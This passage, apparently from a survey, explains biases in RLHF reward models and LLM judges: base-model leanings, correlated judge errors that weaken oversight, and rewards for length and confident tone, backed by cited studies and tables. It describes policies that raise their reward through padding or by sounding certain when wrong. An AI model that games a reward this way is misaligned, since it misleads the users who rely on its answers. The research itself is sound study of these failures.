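The last term is the same for every answer. For any two language models, the log ratio of their probabilities is therefore, up to scale, the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

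$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words. Applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, it ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, although it would also widen if a larger model simply put more of its probability on its top answer.

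### Identical training on different base models

Public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings, and scored the full vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. The Skywork dataset had about 77,000 pairs. They also took samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

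With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy", while the Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors". The rankings levelled off about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. Larger datasets narrowed the gap further, and about 100,000 pairs largely closed it. The source dataset of the pairs made little difference.

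That figure isn't a general threshold. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and found an even stronger lean towards communion than with Gemma. The lean did not fade during training on Skywork, and Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma after about 100,000 pairs. Two public models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a different method, with a penalty that preserves the model's ability to generate text. The penalty may also preserve the base model's leanings, but its contribution is unknown because nobody has trained the same two models on the same data without it.

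A plausible explanation is that few comparisons bear on whether freedom is better than love. When the preference data don't settle a question, the reward model's answer depends on its base model. More data settle more questions, so the base model's effect can shrink as labels accumulate, unlike the length bonus in the first section.

The experiment shows that the scores depend on something besides the preferences in the data. It can't show which model is wrong, because there is no agreed answer to what the greatest thing ever is. One-word answers are also very different from what an assistant normally writes, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens.

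*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, compared reward models trained on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, a family of models derived from Llama. The reward models ranked ordinary answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own base family slightly higher than the other groups did, even when the comparison was limited to reward models trained on the same dataset. Reward models trained on preferences that included Tulu's answers also ranked Tulu's answers higher, regardless of their base model.

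The effect can compound when the policy and the reward model come from the same family. Suppose the starting policy answers "Love" twice as often as "Freedom" and the reward model adds a bonus of 0.1 for "Love". At $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" by $e \approx 2.7$, raising them from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. The penalty on drift does not correct the starting policy's preference for "Love", because it keeps the trained policy close to the starting one.

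### Mixing base models in an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has one Llama-based and one Gemma-based reward model. The first gives "Freedom" a bonus of 0.4 over "Love", the second gives it −0.4, and both have learned a length bonus of 0.405 from the labels. Averaging their scores cancels the difference between the two words but keeps the full length bonus. The models disagree about the words but agree about length, so a penalty on disagreement would act only on the base-model effect.

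Whether the biases cancel this neatly depends on which models are in the ensemble. Adding a Qwen-based model would shift the average back towards communion, and the average of the available model families may not be close to what users value.

Some errors persist when the base model changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from the same training pipeline with different base models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt.

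### How independent are different model families?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. On this larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, as did sharing an architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they shared neither.

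Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between two models' answers, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Their mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands.

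LLM judges make correlated errors when choosing between two answers, just as models do when answering exam questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 preference pairs to nine models from seven families. Their errors were so correlated that, by the effective-size formula in the first section, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. Two judges from the same family had an error correlation only 0.11 higher than two from different families, and on a language-inference task the difference was 0.05. On that task, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models.

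Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found still more overlap among recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the reference answer in 91–93% of pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone. Changing only the training seed helped little, since two such judges had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

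Mistakes in the reference labels may inflate the figure of 0.56, much as a noisy reference model could in the audit by Afrin and Shihab. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so their measured accuracy falls to 91% and their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise and found little effect, but they used open models that were right about 63% of the time, and a few bad labels matter much less at that accuracy. Some of the benchmark's labels also come from GPT-4o, with pairs dropped when Claude disagreed. To avoid that circularity, Kohli used an older version of the benchmark. It still gave an average correlation of 0.44, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

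There is little direct evidence about reward models from different families. Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of five evaluators chose correct answers to mathematics problems 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators. But both of their two-member panels in an earlier comparison came from one family, so they draw no conclusion about whether mixing families helps.

### Labels from the same few judges

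Mixing base models cannot remove a bias that enters through the labels, and one LLM judge can label the data for many reward models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out that preference data often rely on such judges. RewardBench 2, for instance, trained reward models from several base-model families on 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o favours some feature of an answer, reward models from every family learn that bias from the comparisons.

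The choice of judge therefore matters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four automated judges and found a length bias in three but not in the fourth, a Skywork model. Judges can differ in this way even when their accuracy against human preferences is similar.

Using several judges helps if their biases differ, but it can make a common bias worse. Hossain and colleagues describe a popular filter that keeps a comparison only when enough judges agree. Take three judges who each pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, with otherwise independent votes. The majority picks the longer answer 65% of the time. Among pairs on which all three agree, the odds in favour of the longer answer are $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$, or 77%. A reward model trained on those unanimous labels learns a length bonus of

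$$3\ln 1.5 \approx 1.22,$$

three times what it would learn from a single judge. The filter removes the random votes that had partly masked the bias. If the three judges always voted alike, the bonus would stay at 0.405.

A related judge may then miss the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can overrate a model trained on data from models related to the judge. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour any model whose mistakes resemble their own. In their tests, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, the Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%.

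## Length

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced much of this effect to the reward models, and from there to the comparisons used to train them. Researchers had noticed the effect early and mostly blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The experiments used three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs written by a language model that was prompted for one helpful and one unhelpful answer, where the answer to the helpful prompt counts as preferred. The reward models and policies started from LLaMA-family language models with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230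 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the reward gain was length

A policy can raise its reward by writing better answers of the same length or by moving to lengths that score higher. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after training within each bin. With $w_b$ for the share of all answers that fall in bin $b$, the gain that length does not explain is

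$$\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Improvements other than length made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack policy was already writing close to the maximum length before training, so it could gain little by writing more. The WebGPT figure is based on little data, because few answers from the trained policy were as short as those from before training. A second run with three times the penalty on drift kept answers closer to their original length, and the share rose to 15%. The 2% may therefore be too low, but length accounted for most of the gain in both runs.

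Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone. An answer of $\ell$ tokens earned

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which peaks at a target length $L$ and ignores everything else about the answer. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

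| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training on length alone, no penalty on drift | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a token counter. One explanation is that the simulated annotators also liked long answers. That can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length won more often than the longest-of-eight answers did, although it averaged 118 tokens to their 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift helped. It discouraged repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting policy, so the policy had to add length through fuller descriptions. Without the penalty, the advantage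 nearly vanished on WebGPT and RLCD.

### Where the correlation came from

Singhal and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning step in various ways, including adding a length penalty, but answers still grew longer, so they examined the reward models. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports a weaker correlation in two later reward models and also names the preference data as a suspected cause.

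A small tilt toward longer answers in the data can produce correlations like these because the reward models were not very accurate. The longer answer won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, while the reward models' accuracies were 61.5%, 70% and 80%. Always picking the longer answer therefore achieves between 44% and 50% of a reward model's advantage over a coin toss. Training also magnifies the tilt. At the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a win rate of 55.7% is enough to multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300 at the closed-form optimum.

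To find which comparisons led the models to favour length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data and recorded the margin for each comparison, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most comparisons. The longer answer was usually the preferred one when the margin was large and positive, and the rejected one when it was large and negative, so in both cases the models usually scored the longer answer much higher. The researchers conclude that a small set of easy examples may have an outsized influence.

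That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because any model that relies on length will be confident when length agrees with the label and confidently wrong when it doesn't, whichever examples it learned from. When they retrained on roughly half the data, selected for low confidence, the correlation dropped from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, where the pattern had been clearest.

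As a more direct test, Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding comparisons until, for each size of length difference, longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6% and 61.9%, so on WebGPT the reward model had learned almost nothing besides length.

On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. After balancing, length alone no longer predicts the label, but other signs of a helpful answer can still increase with length. For instance, a model told to be unhelpful might leave out detail, and a reward model that favors detail will still give higher scores to long answers.

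### Is a preference for length an error?

Two sample answers in Singhal and colleagues' paper suggest that whether a longer answer is better depends on what the added text says. One question is which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. Before reinforcement learning, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why the other options fail. Another question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was a sentence about muscle memory. The new one adds that falling might hurt, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night. The binning method would count both changes as effects of length.

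The worked example in the first section stipulated that the two answers were equally good, but in real comparisons a longer answer may win because it contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose to split an answer's perceived quality into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \;\propto\; \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}.$$

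Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of length, such as being correct, consistent and civil. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Length matters in this account only because longer answers usually carry more information.

GPT-4 served as both writer and judge in tests of this idea. Answers pasted three times in a row, which made them longer but added no information, won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail had about the same entropy as the originals and also lost to them. When the instructions changed only how much to say, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers raised GPT-4's win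 rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 doesn't judge answers by word count alone, but it provides less evidence about whether GPT-4 is right to prefer answers with more information. Entropy measures how surprising a text is, and readers may not want all the surprising information it contains. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the short one. They also tested only LLM judges, and a reward model that learned from a few thousand comparisons may not distinguish information from padding as well as GPT-4 does.

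In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right weight for length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old probably wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT and divided the comparisons into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. Balancing the data reduced failures on length-neutral comparisons from 64% to 37% but raised them on length-sensitive ones from 19% to 44%.

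Bu and colleagues called a comparison length-neutral if the shorter answer had won and length-sensitive otherwise, without classifying the prompts themselves. A reward model that favours length will do badly on the first group and well on the second whatever the prompts are about, and removing that preference must bring the two failure rates closer together. Their results therefore do not prove that balancing fails on prompts that need long answers. The fall in overall accuracy, from 62.2% to 59.1%, does not prove it either, because the test labels contain the same bias towards longer answers as the training labels.

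Other results in the same paper support the argument better. Bu and colleagues trained a reward model that learns from each prompt how much weight to give length. Its scores were almost uncorrelated with length overall, and it predicted 63.2% of the labels correctly, slightly more than the ordinary model did. If length mattered equally on every prompt, adjusting its weight would have helped little.

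The effect of removing length on accuracy also varied with the data. On a set of assistant dialogues, the balanced model was as accurate as the ordinary one, at about 63%, although its correlation with length was half as strong. On the technical questions in Stack, accuracy fell from 61% to 54%.

Policies trained on balanced rewards show the same unevenness. In the WebGPT experiment of Bu and colleagues, balancing shortened answers to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy. GPT-4o judged the ordinary policy's answers better in 45% of comparisons and the balanced policy's better in 25%, with the rest ties. When Singhal and colleagues balanced Stack, answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary training in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44%. LLMs judged all these comparisons, and their bias toward longer answers would count against the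 balanced policies, so the win on Stack is more convincing than the losses.

### Newer reward models that penalise length

A correct answer to a mathematics problem should score higher than a wrong one whatever their lengths, so such problems can reveal length bias without anyone having to decide what length is worth. Fein and colleagues used them to test five public reward models. The oldest, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model designed more to analyse text than to write it. The Allen Institute for AI trained another from Llama 3.1 8B as part of its work on *RewardBench 2*. Skywork AI trained the other three on a single dataset but started each from a different model: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B.

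For each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model write 100 solutions, then picked one correct and one wrong. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the same model rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

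| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about the same length, and its 83.7% score comes entirely from rating longer text higher. The four newer models tend to rate shorter text higher. Padding the correct solution made the Allen Institute's model switch from a correct choice to an incorrect one on at least a quarter of the problems.

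If the score gap between the correct and the wrong solution is normally distributed, with the same spread in both columns, a success rate of 81.2% implies an average gap of 0.89 standard deviations, and 56.2% implies 0.16. By this rough calculation, wordiness removed about four fifths of the correct solution's average advantage for the Allen Institute's model. For the Skywork models, the reduction ranged from a third, with Llama, to just under a half, with the larger Qwen.

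A reward model can reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem, and Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 also penalized padding. But the penalty is too large, because it lets a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since a language model wrote the long versions and could have made errors in the added explanation.

The newer models also do not penalize length everywhere. On the varied answers in *RewardBench 2*, Fein and colleagues found positive correlations between length and score for all five models, from 0.27 for Skywork's Llama-based model to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so part of the correlation may come from prompts that happen to get long, good answers. Among 64 answers to the same general prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. Singhal and colleagues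 found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023, though with different prompts and policies.

### Why a reversed sign points to the data

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI made its dataset, which keeps 26 million of 40 million collected pairs. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and having language models run code. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and reward models trained on the results helped to filter the rest. These main steps check general quality rather than length. The overcorrection could be a side effect, because an annotator who checks every claim will find more to fault in a long answer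 than in a short one. Nobody has tested that explanation.

Whatever the developers intended, the change of sign is better evidence about the cause than a change of size would be. Many things could weaken a preference for length. A more capable base model, for example, can recognise correct reasoning and so relies less on a crude cue. But that would only move the preference towards zero. Turning a bonus into a penalty requires a push in the opposite direction, and in reward model training the labels determine the direction. If pretrained networks had a built-in bias towards long text, or if all reward models extrapolated towards length in the same way, the bonus should have survived the change of data.

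The three Skywork models help to rule out the base model as the main cause. They were trained on the same data from base models of different families and sizes, and all three penalise the long solutions by 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were trained on different data, and their penalties are further apart, at 7.5 and 25 points. Their training settings may also differ, and their datasets may overlap because both developers drew on an earlier Skywork collection.

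The comparison with DeBERTa is much less controlled. That model differs from the others in design, size, age and data, and it can't do the mathematics, so the test by Fein and colleagues does not prove on its own that the data reversed the sign. The older experiments provide the missing control because they changed only the data. On WebGPT, with the same LLaMA model and method, balancing took the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons of which answer was less harmful, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. A policy trained on that reward did not write longer answers, presumably because a brief refusal is often the safest reply.

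Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing on several base models:

| Base model | Correlation with length, original data | Correlation with length, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.27 | −0.04 |

Every base model learned a preference for length from the original labels, and every one lost most or all of it when the data changed. The strength of the preference also varied with the base model, but it depended mainly on the data.

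The same experiment has yet to be done at the scale of the newer models. It would involve training one base model on the curated pairs and, separately, on the raw pool they came from, then running the mathematics test on both versions. Liu and colleagues trained on both curated and uncurated pairs, but they compared average benchmark scores, which can hide a change in the preference for length.

An ensemble of the three Skywork models would still penalise length despite its mix of base models, because all three do. Adding the DeBERTa model would offset some of the penalty, but only because its error happens to be in the opposite direction, and that model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

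## Confident tone

Labellers can quickly tell which answer sounds more confident, but checking whether an answer is true takes work. A labeller who can't or doesn't check can only reward how the answer sounds. A reward model trained on such choices scores answers higher for sounding confident, and a policy can then raise its score by sounding certain when it is wrong.

### Errors that raters miss

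Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers and counted the errors that raters noticed. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

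| Instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the prompt, raters | Misstated the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Assertive answers contained the most factual errors, but raters reported the fewest in them. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. The researchers' own percentages come from small samples, matching 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so chance could explain the difference between those two rates. For assertive answers, the gap between the researchers' error rate of 24.6% and the raters' 2.2% is much too wide to be due to chance.

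The instructions told these raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Tone also affected how often they noticed that an answer misstated the prompt, which they could have checked by rereading the prompt. Lack of time or effort can therefore have the same effect as lack of knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise warn that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

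Assertiveness also had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence of a bias because the instructions changed more than the tone. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about it and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, and raters had good reason to give answers like these lower scores.

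### Hedges in the preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same bias in the four preference datasets behind OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the oldest of the five models in the previous section. They searched for hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. These datasets therefore show a slight bias against hedging but none in favor of emphatic certainty.

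A plain statement may sound confident enough without an expression of certainty. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI system's answers. Participants chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time when it opened with a plain statement or an expression of certainty, and about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge.

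The counts of hedges don't show that labellers were reacting to tone, because hedged answers may also be wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues asked language models exam questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A labeller who cared only about correctness, and tossed a coin when both answers were right or both wrong, would choose the emphatic answer over the hedged one with probability

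$$0.5 + \frac{0.53 - 0.32}{2} = 0.605.$$

The preference data is tilted less strongly than this against hedged texts, which won about 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Careful labellers who ignored tone could have produced the whole difference.

The reward model penalises hedges much more than the labellers did. Zhou and colleagues had it score various openings as answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the 9% difference means that labellers preferred plain texts to hedged ones by 54.5% to 45.5%, a reward model that matched them would score the two about 0.18 apart. The actual gap was 5.89. The training data contained few answers as short as these openings, so much of the penalty may come from extrapolation or from the base model.

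### Why more labellers of the same kind don't help

Suppose that one answer is wrong but confident and the other is right but hedged. A fraction $c$ of labellers check the facts and choose the right answer. The rest go by tone and choose the confident answer with probability $t$. The wrong answer then wins with probability

$$(1-c)\,t.$$

If 20% of labellers check and $t = 0.7$, the wrong answer wins 56% of the time, and a reward model that fits these labels scores it 0.24 higher than the right answer. As with the length bonus, more labels of this kind make the estimate more precise but do not remove the bias. Taking a majority vote of five labellers raises the wrong answer's win rate to 61%.

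Increasing the share of labellers who check helps. In this example, the right answer wins more than half the time once $c$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2t)$, or about 29%, and it wins 65% of the time if half of the labellers check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest another remedy, offering labellers a "cannot judge" option and not penalising them for using it. If everyone who hadn't checked chose that option, the remaining labels would all favour the right answer. But this depends on labellers recognising when they can't judge, and a confident tone may convince them that they can.

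### Confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from an earlier version of *RewardBench 2* and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. All the models they tested tended to favour the copy with the higher confidence score, even for answers that the benchmark marks as worse. The bias was weaker without an instruction explaining the scale.

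Reward models probably did not learn this preference directly from labellers. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no requests for confidence scores and no answers that include them. The models may have generalised from confident wording in the labelled answers, or inherited an association between high ratings and good work from their base models.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and found that the confidence level a model favoured was sometimes correlated with whether it could identify the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama-based model and zero for the DeBERTa model.

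Leng and colleagues propose two fixes, named after the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ with high ($h$) and low ($l$) confidence scores. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+,h)-r(y^+,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y^-,l)-r(y^-,h)\big).$$

A reward model that adds the same bonus $d$ to every confident answer has a loss of $-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d=0$, so training removes a uniform bonus. To lower the loss further, the reward model has to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-M relies on the original labels, so if labellers preferred a wrong answer because it sounded sure, the reward model is trained to favour high confidence on that answer.

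PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It strips the confidence score $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from the policy's answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

If an answer scores 1 above the average, its reward rises by 1 when the policy states full confidence and falls by 1 when it states none. For answers below the average, full confidence lowers the reward and no confidence raises it. This method uses the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness, so it doesn't remove any bonus the reward model gives for assertive wording in the answer itself.

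The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

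| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The third row and PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's confidence scores became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the bias does reach the policy when the policy has to state its confidence. Both fixes reduced the calibration error, but neither made the scores more informative than they had been before reinforcement learning. A policy that always claimed a confidence of 7.7 out of 10 would have almost no calibration error here, but its scores would not help anyone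 decide which answers to trust. On school mathematics answered without written working, accuracy was about 11%, and the calibration error stayed at 0.8 or more under both fixes.

### Hedged answers whose truth is known

Fein and colleagues separated tone from accuracy by using questions with known answers, from four tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". For a reward model that is capable of the task, they propose the ordering

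$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but hedging a wrong answer can keep people from relying on it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an AI system hedged when it was wrong and sounded certain when it was right. Participants who received feedback learned to rely on these signals and made the right decision 97% of the time.

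None of the five reward models followed the ordering. The table averages the results over the four tests.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Fall in accuracy due to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
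| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |

All five models preferred wrong answers that were stated plainly, except that the Allen Institute's model chose the hedged version 63% of the time on one of the knowledge tests. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points and left three of the models choosing the wrong answer more often than not. The DeBERTa model lost the least, but it was right only about half the time to begin with. Because all five models have this bias, an ensemble of them would have it too.

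The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. Under the proposed ordering, a model that mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one should score the hedged version higher.

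The hedge also made each answer seven words longer, so the models' length biases could contribute, but seven words is very little compared with the roughly 300 added in the length test. Fein and colleagues reduce the hedging penalty by removing a direction from the reward model's internal representation. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the final layer to weaken the influence of confidence and other surface features.

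### Can the labels explain the penalty?

Fein and colleagues show that the reward models make an error, but they don't trace it to the labels. Zhou and colleagues describe the labels with counts but don't control for correctness. Hosking and colleagues come closest to observing the bias in labellers directly, but their raters were marking errors, not choosing between answers.

Even well-informed labellers could produce a large penalty for hedging. Suppose they know that an answer is right, and choose its plain version over its hedged version 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model bases the score gap on how consistent the preference is, regardless of how serious the fault is, so a trivial fault like hedging creates a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Suppose also that errors are often hard to spot, so labellers choose right answers over wrong ones only 80% of the time, which makes correctness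 worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A reward model that adds the two effects will score a hedged correct answer 0.81 below a plain wrong one.

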